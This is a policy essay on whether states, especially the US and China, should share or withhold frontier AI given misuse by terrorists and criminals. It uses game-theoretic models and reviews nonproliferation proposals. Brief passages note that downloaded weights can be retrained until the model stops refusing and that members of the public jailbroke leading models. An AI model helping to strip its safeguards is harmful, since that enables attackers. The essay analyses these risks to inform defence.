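# Whether states should share or withhold advanced AI when non-state groups could misuse it

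## Non-state actors, advanced AI and what states can share or withhold

In an interview during a summit in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to prevent non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). In the same interview, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI.

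The two aims can conflict. A state may have to tell its rival something useful, such as how it tests its models or which attackers it is watching, to keep a dangerous capability from third parties, but it should tell the rival as little as possible if it wants to keep its lead. The same question arises with allies and with smaller states that armed groups threaten, though the answer may well be different for them. The May announcement has not settled the matter. By September it had become a plan for a dialogue and an incident channel, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these have no means of enforcement or verification.

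A non-state actor is a person or group that acts outside any government's command. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* lists individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations, and insurgent forces also fit the definition. AI companies are literally non-state actors too, but the term usually excludes them in this debate. The distinction is less clear when a group acts as a proxy for a government that arms, pays or shelters it.

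A non-state group might want a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models existing at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the models a state would withhold as "frontier" change as the technology advances.

A trained model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are external, such as filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring users and closing accounts. A company that hosts a model on its own computers keeps both kinds in place. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and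 colleagues, 2026) states that someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid the external safeguards and retrain the model until it no longer refuses. Safeguards on hosted models can also fail. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from members of the public.

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it, so it depends on what the attacker could already do. A professional ransomware gang may gain only speed from a model that gives a novice an entirely new ability, and a model that repeats what any library holds gives little uplift to either. Qi Haotian, who wrote a reply to Chan as a member of the same US-China expert dialogue, treats uplift as one of several factors that determine the danger. The others are the speed and scale of automated harm, the difficulty of tracing an attacker, the link to sensitive fields such as biology, and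 weak law enforcement. Qi argues that systemic risk comes from the combination of these factors. If Qi is right, ranking models by capability is a poor way to predict where harm will start.

### How misuse could destabilise a region

Crime destabilizes a region when a state cannot contain the damage or when one government holds another responsible for it. Most crime, however damaging, does not have this effect.

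Cyberattacks on weakly defended states fit the former case. Chan describes hundreds or thousands of AI agents working in parallel to find security flaws and write code to exploit them, against a target such as a bank or a major utility. A rich country has people to restore the service, but many developing countries, Qi observes, are more exposed to cybercrime and less able to respond. Qi adds that a fairly small group could therefore cause disruption out of proportion to its size, with effects on neighbouring states. A long power cut in the capital also has political consequences when the government is already unpopular.

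AI would help biological and chemical attackers mainly by supplying knowledge they lack about where to obtain materials, what to do with them in a laboratory and how to disperse the product. Chan singles out dispersal as a step that would otherwise hold attackers back. Chemical agents do their harm near the point of release, but a contagious pathogen spreads across borders, and governments that suspect a deliberate release may close frontiers or look for a culprit before anyone has established the facts. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings exchange, points out that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes nuclear sites comparatively easy to watch.

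Cheap autonomous drones could find, follow and strike a target without a pilot. Insurgents who have them can attack officials and infrastructure far from the territory they hold. If the insurgents shelter in a neighboring country, the state under attack has a reason to strike there too, which would turn a domestic insurgency into a dispute between two governments.

The harm from fabricated media depends heavily on timing. Qi thinks deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) do limited harm in isolation but become destabilising as part of a coordinated campaign in a fragile political setting. During a border stand-off, people might need to believe a false recording of a general ordering an advance for only a few hours for it to do harm.

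A group could also attack one country and make the attack appear to come from another, a case Chan gives. Most of the damage would come from the victim's response, so the attacker could benefit without destroying anything directly. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government was behind it.

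Qiao and colleagues count criminal misuse among the risks that have already caused considerable harm, whereas the accounts of engineered pathogens and self-guiding drones describe what AI may make possible.

### What a state can give, and what it can take back

States can share or withhold at least six kinds of thing. The table gives a rough judgement of who could sensibly receive each and whether the giver could reverse the decision.

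| | Ally | Threatened regional state | Rival | Public | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes, under licence | Some, under licence | As rented computing time | Not after delivery; later sales and rentals can stop |
| Model weights | Yes, if its security is good | Rarely | Only by accepting loss of control | Yes, by open release | No |
| Supervised access to a model | Yes | Yes, for vetted users | Possible, politically hard | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, except for what users have already obtained |
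| Safeguards and testing methods | Yes | Yes | General methods | General methods | No |
| Defensive tools | Yes | Yes | Finished repairs more easily than the tools | Finished repairs | Hosted tools yes, copies no |
| Intelligence on attackers | Yes | Yes, on threats to that state | Limited extracts | General warnings | No |

Chips are the most familiar thing states can share or withhold, and governments already share them to varying degrees. In the week of the Beijing summit, Lawder wrote, Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, the second most powerful chip from the American company Nvidia. Because chips are general-purpose, a state that supplies them for cyber defence has no simple way to limit them to that use.

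Weights are the hardest to share only in part. After a developer publishes them, hosting sites can remove the files, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues stress that motivated actors can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. Giving weights privately to one ally is a smaller step than publishing them, but it adds another place where they could be stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights, but they cited research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

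Supervised access avoids much of this, because the user sends requests and the owner keeps the weights. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model publicly. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, as MacCarthy and Schonander report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

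Events two months later showed how quickly access can end. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company would comply by disabling both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it had done so by the next day. Accounts of what happened next differ. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported on 30 June that the Commerce Department had lifted the limits on both models, but MacCarthy and Schonander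 wrote in mid-July that Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American users. No order can recover what users have already learned from a model, including any software flaw it found for them.

Some safeguards and testing methods are among the safest things to share with a rival, but others carry risks. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judge that rivals can work together most easily on written procedures and on ways to verify claims about AI systems, since much of that work concerns what both sides already know. They are warier of joint testing. A test of whether a model can do something dangerous often includes techniques for getting the best performance from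 it, and a rival can use those techniques to improve its own models. Anyone trying to build the dangerous capability can also use the test to measure their progress.

Defensive tools can also be misused, because software that finds flaws for owners to repair will find the same flaws for intruders. A state can reduce this risk by sharing the repairs and withholding the tool, although a published repair also shows attackers where to look in systems that don't yet have it installed.

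Sharing even narrow intelligence on attackers could be useful. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, suggest exchanging examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, suspected aims and categories of attacker. That would help each side recognise tactics the other has already encountered. It would also reveal some of what each side can observe, and neither could take that information back.

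### Relative gains and the weakest link

A state concerned with relative gains cares how much it gains compared with a rival, as well as whether it gains at all. Suppose two rivals pool their methods for testing whether a model can help a novice break into a power station's computers. Both become safer from criminals. But the state with the weaker models also learns how to get more out of them, and if that helps it catch up, the leader has given up part of its lead in exchange for some safety. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the main reasons why a leading state may refuse to cooperate. Bessent took the leader's view when he said, in Lawder's account, that he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead.

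In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. If nine developers block requests for help with a pathogen and a tenth does not, a group that wants help will go to the tenth. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes common American and Chinese guidelines to prevent it. If misuse is a weakest-link problem, one state's poor safeguards endanger other states, and there is a case for a rival to help improve them even if it gets nothing in return.

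Real cases are rarely as simple as this example. If the tenth developer's model is much weaker than the others, the group gets less help from it, so a careless developer matters only when its model is good enough for the task. There may also be an eleventh developer in a country that no agreement covers. For these reasons, Zheng Lefeng, who also contributed to the Brookings exchange, argues that cooperation between Washington and Beijing is necessary but far from sufficient.

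Sharing a testing method may both strengthen the weakest link and narrow the leader's advantage, so states that agree on every fact about the method could still disagree about whether to share it.

### Companies hold the capabilities, governments direct them

Companies own most frontier models because they paid to build them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developers need paying customers, mostly civilian, to recover the money. So the developer usually decides how widely to offer a model, even when the decision looks like foreign policy. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

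Governments still have considerable power over these firms. They license chip exports and, as the June order showed, can use the same kind of authority to control access to a finished model. Bessent said that Washington was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the Treasury was working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the weaknesses that Mythos had exposed. In China, a think tank under the industry ministry has published voluntary safety commitments that several leading developers signed. To protect their model weights, companies also need the classified intelligence that governments hold about attackers.

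This control is uneven and can be clumsy. An order that concerned foreign nationals also cut off every American customer. The control works best on chips that have not shipped and models that a company still hosts. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese developers publish almost all their models openly. Beijing could order a developer to stop offering downloads of released models, but it could not retrieve the copies already downloaded.

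### Four positions

Advocates of joint restriction want rival powers to agree on limits that keep the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors everywhere. Others want the leading state to keep its lead by guarding its chips, models and methods from rivals as well as criminals, because they expect a rival to exploit whatever it receives. A more selective approach would give defensive capabilities to chosen allies and threatened states before attackers obtain anything comparable. Supporters of wide access expect capabilities to spread regardless, and would rather give them to many defenders and build resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

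## How a threat from third parties changes two rivals' choices: a worked model

Two rival states that both fear terrorists and criminals must each make two decisions about AI. The first is whether to give the other state something useful, such as a tool that finds and repairs software flaws. The second is whether to keep its own most dangerous models from the public when it cannot be sure that the other will do the same. The two calculations below use invented numbers to show the logic.

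### Giving a rival a defensive tool

A state that gives a defensive tool to a rival can become safer itself, because attackers may work from the rival's territory or exploit software that both countries use. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm to the giver and has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is 10 units a year. If the rival's use of the tool cuts the chance to 6%, the expected harm falls to 6 units, and the giver's yearly benefit from sharing is 4 units.

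Sharing also has two drawbacks. The rival grows stronger, perhaps because the tool also protects its military networks, and the giver counts that as a loss of 3. The tool may also leak to attackers. If leakage adds half a percentage point to the chance of an attack, the giver counts that as a loss of 0.5. A state should share when the fall in its own expected loss exceeds the sum of these two losses. Here 4 exceeds 3.5, so it should share.

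| | Yearly chance of attack, before and after sharing | Benefit | Rival's advantage | Cost of leakage | Net | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 10% to 6% | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | +0.5 | Share |
| Larger leak | 10% to 6% | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | Withhold |
| Threat doubles | 20% to 12% | 8 | 3 | 2 | +3 | Share |
| Threat doubles and leakage grows | 20% to 12% | 8 | 3 | 6 | −1 | Withhold |

(The second column leaves out the attacks that leakage adds.)

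A leak of 2 points is enough to reverse the first decision. When the threat doubles, the tool still prevents two-fifths of attacks, but preventing them is now worth 8 points, so the state should share again. However, leakage may also rise. If there are more attackers, or more capable ones, more of them will try to steal the tool and more will know how to use it. If leakage reaches 6 points, the state should withhold. A growing threat raises both the benefit and the harm of sharing, so a state cannot infer from the threat alone that it should share more.

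How leakage grows matters more than its initial size. In the last row, the tool removes 40% of the original threat but the leak adds back 30%, for a net protection of 10%. That protection is worth 2 when the chance of attack is 20%, too little to offset the rival's advantage, but it would be worth 4 if the chance were 40%. If the leak added back as much as the tool removed, no threat would be large enough to justify sharing.

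The result also depends on whether attacks become more frequent or more damaging. Suppose the chance of attack stays at 10% and the damage doubles to 200. The benefit is again 8, but a 2-point leak now costs 4, so sharing wins by only 1, compared with 3 when attacks became twice as likely. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, split the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the share that succeed and the severity of each. They judge it likely that AI help with planning will raise attempts and successes, but only a realistic possibility that it will raise severity, because carrying out an attack remains hard. If they are right, AI will change the chance of attack more than the damage.

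The rival's advantage is the least tangible part of the calculation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers one way to model it, in which a state's security equals its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability. If the coefficient is 0.5, a tool that adds 6 to the rival's capability reduces the giver's security by 3. If it is zero, the rival's gains don't affect the state's security, and only leakage counts against sharing. The coefficient can also be negative, so that one state's gains make the other safer. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that after Hitler's rise Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed. Sharing is therefore much easier to justify with an ally than with a rival, provided the ally can keep the tool secure.

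Like the tests described earlier, some safety training can also help a rival improve its models. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They also warn that a partner could plant hidden weaknesses in infrastructure the two sides build together, a danger that neither cost in the table covers.

### Restricting dangerous models together

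The second decision depends on what the rival does. Each state either restricts its most dangerous models or releases them. If only one releases, it gains *b* = 3 in customers and influence, and the other loses *c* = 2 by giving these up. If either releases, each state also loses *h*, the harm from non-state attackers, who need only one source. If both release, each loses only *h*, because neither gains an advantage over the other. If both restrict, each gets zero.

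With a mild threat, *h* = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with State A's first in each pair.

| *h* = 2 | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| **A releases** | 1, −4 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If B restricts, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by restricting. If B releases, A gets −2 by releasing and −4 by restricting. The same is true for B, so both release and each gets −2.

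With a severe threat, *h* = 5, the game changes.

| *h* = 5 | B restricts | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 0, 0 | −7, −2 |
| **A releases** | −2, −7 | −5, −5 |

If B restricts, A's best reply is now to restrict too, because releasing alone brings −2. If B releases, A's best reply is still to release. This is an assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. It has two stable outcomes: both states restrict, or both release. The game changes to this form once the harm *h* exceeds the gain *b*, because a state that releases alone gets *b* − *h* and so no longer gains by cheating on a rival that restricts.

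Several formal studies of AI races find the same kind of switch, though mostly for a different danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game (which it calls a trust dilemma) because the race endangers everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build the technology, its formulas give an assurance game when the harm from a catastrophe is between about 0.8 and 2.2 times the value of a safe win. Below that range both states race, and above it both pause. The catastrophe in this model is loss of control over the AI, which threatens whoever builds it. Misuse is a weaker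 motive for restraint where a state expects the attackers to strike somebody else. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is closer to the present case. It adds misuse and proliferation to a race model and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

### How much confidence restraint requires

A severe threat makes joint restriction stable, but it doesn't ensure that the two states reach it. Suppose A believes B will restrict with probability *q*. Compared with releasing, restricting leaves A better off by *h* − *b* if B restricts and worse off by *c* if B releases. Restricting is therefore worthwhile when *q*(*h* − *b*) exceeds (1 − *q*)*c*, that is, when *q* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *h* − *b*).

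Just past the switch, at *h* = 3.5, a state must be 80% sure of its rival's restraint before restricting, so two governments could agree that joint restriction is best and still both release. The required confidence falls to 50% at *h* = 5 and 29% at *h* = 8.

Jervis holds that fear of exploitation is the main driver of the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. In this game, a state that restricts alone ends up with −7 at *h* = 5, but attackers would have caused 5 of that loss anyway once the rival released. Trusting the wrong rival adds only 2. Halving that added loss to 1 would lower the required confidence from 50% to 33%. A state might do so by keeping an equally good model ready to release if the rival breaks its word. As Jervis points out, states that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what the other side does.

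Confidence can also rise. Jervis suggests raising it through inspection and by breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. If every payoff is divided by ten, a state needs the same confidence to cooperate but risks only a tenth as much to learn about its rival. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, examines costly signals, gestures that a state intending to cheat would lose too much by making. Kydd finds that they work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. Delaying a profitable release before the rival has promised anything could be such a signal.

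Repetition also helps, though less than it does in trade. When a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely, the prospect of retaliation can make cooperation worthwhile. A state can retaliate against a release by releasing its own next model, but neither side can recall weights that are already public, so the first defection may cause most of the harm.

### When the unstable region is far away

So far both states have faced the same harm, but suppose AI-equipped insurgents threaten a region that borders one great power and is an ocean away from the other. If either state releases, the nearby state loses 5 and the distant state loses 2. The distant state is still in a prisoner's dilemma, because it does better by releasing whatever the other state does. The nearby state would join a mutual restriction, but it knows its rival will release, so it releases too. The nearby state ends with −5 and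 the distant state with −2, though both would have had zero under a mutual restriction.

Jervis describes a similar inequality after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could ignore minor wars and revolutions on the Continent until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria, with strong neighbours and restless subjects, would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Austria wanted the great powers to regulate most disputes jointly, and Britain wanted a looser arrangement.

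The nearby state can offer to pay the distant state only if both restrict. The distant state would have a net gain of 1 from releasing alone, so it needs a payment of more than 1. The nearby state would lose 2 by releasing alone, so it will not pay more than 2. A payment of 1.5 satisfies both and produces an assurance game. The game is fragile because each state must now be more than 80% confident that the other will restrict. If the distant state's harm were only 0.5, it would need more than 2.5, which the nearby state would not pay. In general, a payment can work only if the two states' harms add up to more than twice the gain from releasing alone, before harm is subtracted.

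Jervis argues that a state benefits from raising its rival's gains from cooperation, even if the rival keeps all of them, provided they don't make the rival more dangerous later. The nearby state may meet that condition by offering trade concessions or help with a different security problem, but perhaps not by offering advanced chips, which bring back the rival's advantage from the first calculation. Bargaining also gives the distant state a reason to understate its fear of the attackers, because it can expect the nearby state to ask for more if it admits that it badly needs the agreement.

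### When a third supplier releases anyway

Now suppose a developer in a third country releases a comparable model whatever the two rivals do. Both lose *h* in every case. At *h* = 5, each gets −5 whether both restrict or both release, while a state that releases alone gets −2. Restraint no longer benefits either state, so each releases. A higher *h* doesn't change this, because neither rival's choice affects whether they lose it.

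The third release is usually uncertain. If it has a 20% chance, joint restriction prevents an expected harm of 4 instead of 5, and the required confidence rises from 50% to 67%. At 40%, the prevented harm falls to 3, which equals the gain from releasing, and the game is no longer an assurance game. A third supplier whose model is weaker or arrives two years later also reduces the value of restraint, but only partly. Restraint then prevents the extra harm that the better or earlier model would have caused, so its value depends on the diffusion lag. Brundage and Werner (2025) note in *America First Meets Safety First* that as the United States and China advance the frontier, it becomes easier for others to replicate their systems. If so, third suppliers will become more likely over time.

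Joint restriction is a weakest-link problem because any one supplier can undo it by releasing the AI. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that people underprovide weakest-link goods less severely than ordinary public goods, because nobody can shirk and still enjoy the full benefit of what others do. Laboratory experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this prediction. The result is somewhat encouraging for two states that both fear the attackers, but much less so for a group in which one member gains from release and barely feels the harm, since that member can undo the restriction alone.

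Hirshleifer contrasts this with a best-shot good, whose supply equals the largest single contribution and which people underprovide more severely than ordinary public goods. Repairs to widely used software are closer to this type. Once one capable party has found a flaw and published the repair, everyone can install it, and a second party that finds the same flaw adds little. The third supplier cannot undo the repair by refusing to take part, so repairs remain worth sharing even where joint restriction has failed. But each state may leave the expensive search to the other.

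The two rivals can also try to pay or pressure the third supplier into joining them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with some of their client states over the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each additional supplier would require more payment or pressure.

### When one state is behind

The calculations simply treat the rival's advantage as a loss and greater safety as a gain, but formal work on technology races gives reasons to doubt both assumptions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose technical knowledge grows randomly from one period to the next. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster for the two of them,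 such as a terrorist group obtaining a weapon of mass destruction. Losing the race also harms a state, by an amount called enmity, but always less than a disaster does.

When enmity is high and the state that is behind has a fair chance of winning with what it has, it cuts corners on safety. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, and the shared risk falls. When enmity is moderate, or the state is too far behind to have much chance, it waits, and catching up raises that risk. So the 3 subtracted from the giver's payoff for its rival's advantage could be too high when enmity is high and the race is fairly close, and too low in the other cases. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which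 suggests that past conduct shapes the confidence on which the assurance game depends.

Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one low-enmity example, both states hold back from the powerful version while each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Below about 17%, they always deploy the most powerful version they can. A shared safety method that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking. The effect matters less between bitter rivals, who may already be deploying their riskiest systems. Given risk compensation, a state making the first calculation should estimate how its rival will behave with the tool, as well as how well the tool works.

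According to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory. In the restriction game, such a race would raise both *b* and *c*, so the harm from non-state attackers would have to be larger before restraint became stable.

### What the model leaves out

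The restriction game assumes that one release does as much harm as two. If a second release adds more than 2 to each state's harm, perhaps because the two models have different strengths, the game changes again. With *h* = 5, restricting becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. With *h* = 2, the game becomes Chicken, in which each state wants the other to hold back and tries to convince it that it must.

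The game also offers only two options, although staged access lies between restriction and release. It leaves out how a public model benefits defenders, which could shrink or cancel *h*. It treats each state as a single decision-maker, although companies control most releases and, as Roussel and colleagues note of their own model, politicians also want to win the next election. Finally, it assumes that the attackers harm both states, but a government that arms a proxy against its rival may count some of that harm as a gain.

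The harm may also extend beyond the attack itself. Kempkey and colleagues trace how regional conflicts can draw in great powers on opposite sides. They multiply the rate of such conflicts by the chances that great powers become involved, that the crisis escalates, and that nobody defuses it. Even a small chance of war between the two rivals could outweigh the direct damage and raise *h* past the switch point.

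*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* raises the more basic objection that the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt are both usually inadequate models of international conflict. It recommends studying how states enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. For AI, that would mean asking who could detect a forbidden release and what they could do about it after the weights were public.

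Replacing the invented numbers requires knowing how likely AI-enabled attacks are, how much damage they do, and how much of that damage AI adds. The transfer decision also depends on what share of attacks a defensive tool prevents, how often such tools leak, and what a rival gains from one. The restriction game requires estimates of the commercial and strategic value of releasing first, the time before a third supplier catches up, and each government's confidence in the other. Approximate answers may not be enough, since raising the rival's advantage from 3 to 3.6 in the first calculation reverses the decision. The assessments by Kempkey and colleagues cover only the direction in which a risk is moving, not how far it moves.

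## The case for rivals to restrict access together

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for joint restriction on the grounds that rivals rarely give up a weapon they both want but may well agree to keep it from everyone else. They expect a voluntary pause in AI development to fail because armed forces want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. Yet they think every great power has an interest in keeping those capabilities from terrorists, even while it competes with the others. Their plan covers more than non-state misuse, since they use "rogue actors" to mean small pariah states as well as terrorist groups.

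Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence between the great powers. If one state tries to dominate the rest by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, they expect its rivals to sabotage the project by covert hacking or, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat can restrain a government, which has a project to lose and can weigh the risk, but it works poorly against a cult or a lone attacker, whose behaviour is harder to predict, so the plan for them is to limit capabilities instead. Deterrence also depends on nonproliferation, because a standoff between cautious governments might not last if extremists had large stocks of chips.

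### Guarding chips, weights and public models

The nonproliferation plan starts with chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat like enriched uranium. A seller of high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Firms with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the chips in data centres with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. New firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip, could use signal delays from known landmarks to locate the chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and disable it if it had left its permitted country.

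Chip controls work best against anyone who wants to train a powerful model or run many copies of one. Few criminals would try to train one, and a group that downloads an open-weight model needs only enough hardware to run it. Chip controls therefore do little against non-state attackers unless the weights of the most dangerous models stay secure.

To secure their models, companies would give access only to employees who need it and watch for insiders who might leak a model because they believe everyone should have it. Governments would let firms vet their staff more thoroughly and would share what they know about hackers' methods. States would also agree on a level of danger above which a model's weights must not be published. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at models that match an expert virologist.

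They want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders. They argue that stopping the best foreign intelligence services as well could take years of extreme effort, and that the United States would lose much of its talent in the process. At most American AI companies, at least a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Moving the remaining staff to an isolated site could also provoke the sabotage that the deterrence proposal describes. Theft by a rival government is serious, but they think publication may be far worse, because nobody can reverse it and terrorists are far more likely than governments to make bioweapons.

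*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also doubts that company security can withstand well-resourced states, but points out that a state that has stolen secrets could keep them from spreading further. Once Chinese intelligence has copied an American model, terrorists can steal it from either country, so each power has an interest in its rival's security.

Even the lower standard is hard to meet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, roughly the attackers Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

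The rest of the plan covers models the public can use. Besides the usual refusal training and filters, developers would add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. A virologist who proved a legitimate need could get fuller access. Governments would test the safeguards themselves, since much of the relevant weapons knowledge is secret. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing, because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up. A developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause grave harm.

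They do not expect any of this to be airtight. They want to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Helen Toner, a critic of nonproliferation, would make those preparations the main goal from the start. They want this delay because they think attackers have the advantage in the worst cases. Operators of power grids and water systems can leave known flaws unrepaired for years, and a new pathogen spreads far faster than a cure can be developed.

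### What Washington and Beijing could do together

*Superintelligence Strategy* mostly describes what each state should do at home. Members of a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without representing their governments, have worked on how the two rivals might coordinate. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run the dialogue since 2019. Its essays on non-state actors include those by Chan, Qi, Zheng and O'Hanlon.

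Chan's common guidelines against safety arbitrage would cover what public models may help with in cyber, chemical and biological matters. The case for them is strong for models that companies host but much weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals the guidelines require from those models. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to press China on open models, since Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry, and Washington's own policy is to encourage such models. A red line covering only the most dangerous weights would require less of both governments than a general limit on open release.

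Chan's proposal to exchange information on attackers has a similar logic. An attacker who splits an operation between American and Chinese models may leave only fragments of evidence with each company, and the pattern may appear only when the two countries compare them. They have some practice at this from limited cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.

Chan would also set up emergency channels so that each government could ask about attacks that seemed to come from the other's territory. Regular exchanges in quiet periods would keep the channels working. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would start more modestly, with named contact points in the relevant agencies. Governments have the authority to act, but much of the expertise is in companies and universities, so an official who answers the call may not know what the model in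 question can do. Xiao, who is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre behind the dialogue, considers non-state misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao also suggests a list of protected infrastructure and a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Unless the lists exempted governments, they would also restrict the two states' own hackers, which may make the lists harder to agree on.

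Qi thinks cooperation is feasible if it meets three conditions. First, it should address specific dangers, such as intrusions into hospital networks or help with designing pathogens, and leave political values aside. Second, it should advance in small, separate steps, such as parallel limits on chemical and biological outputs or joint discussion of scenarios, so that each side can learn about the other without revealing much about itself. Third, it must be compatible with development. Qi wants to strengthen institutions and technical safeguards instead of "imposing broad limitations on capability diffusion". This third condition is hard to reconcile with licensing chips the way uranium is licensed.

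Zheng reaches a similar view from the history of nuclear weapons. Zheng argues that the nuclear regime kept these weapons from terrorists through strict control of materials, a duty on governments to police their own institutions and citizens, and a consensus that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. The models, computing power and data behind AI are much harder to control because they are spread across civilian life, so Zheng would concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses.

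Zheng wants any agreement between the two powers to expand into a multilateral one, because a third supplier can undo a bilateral restriction, as in the restriction game. The two governments would first revive talks on non-state risks, then agree on bilateral red lines, and then take those red lines to regional forums and the United Nations. The last step may be the hardest, because a third country with a promising AI industry has more to lose from the red lines than one without.

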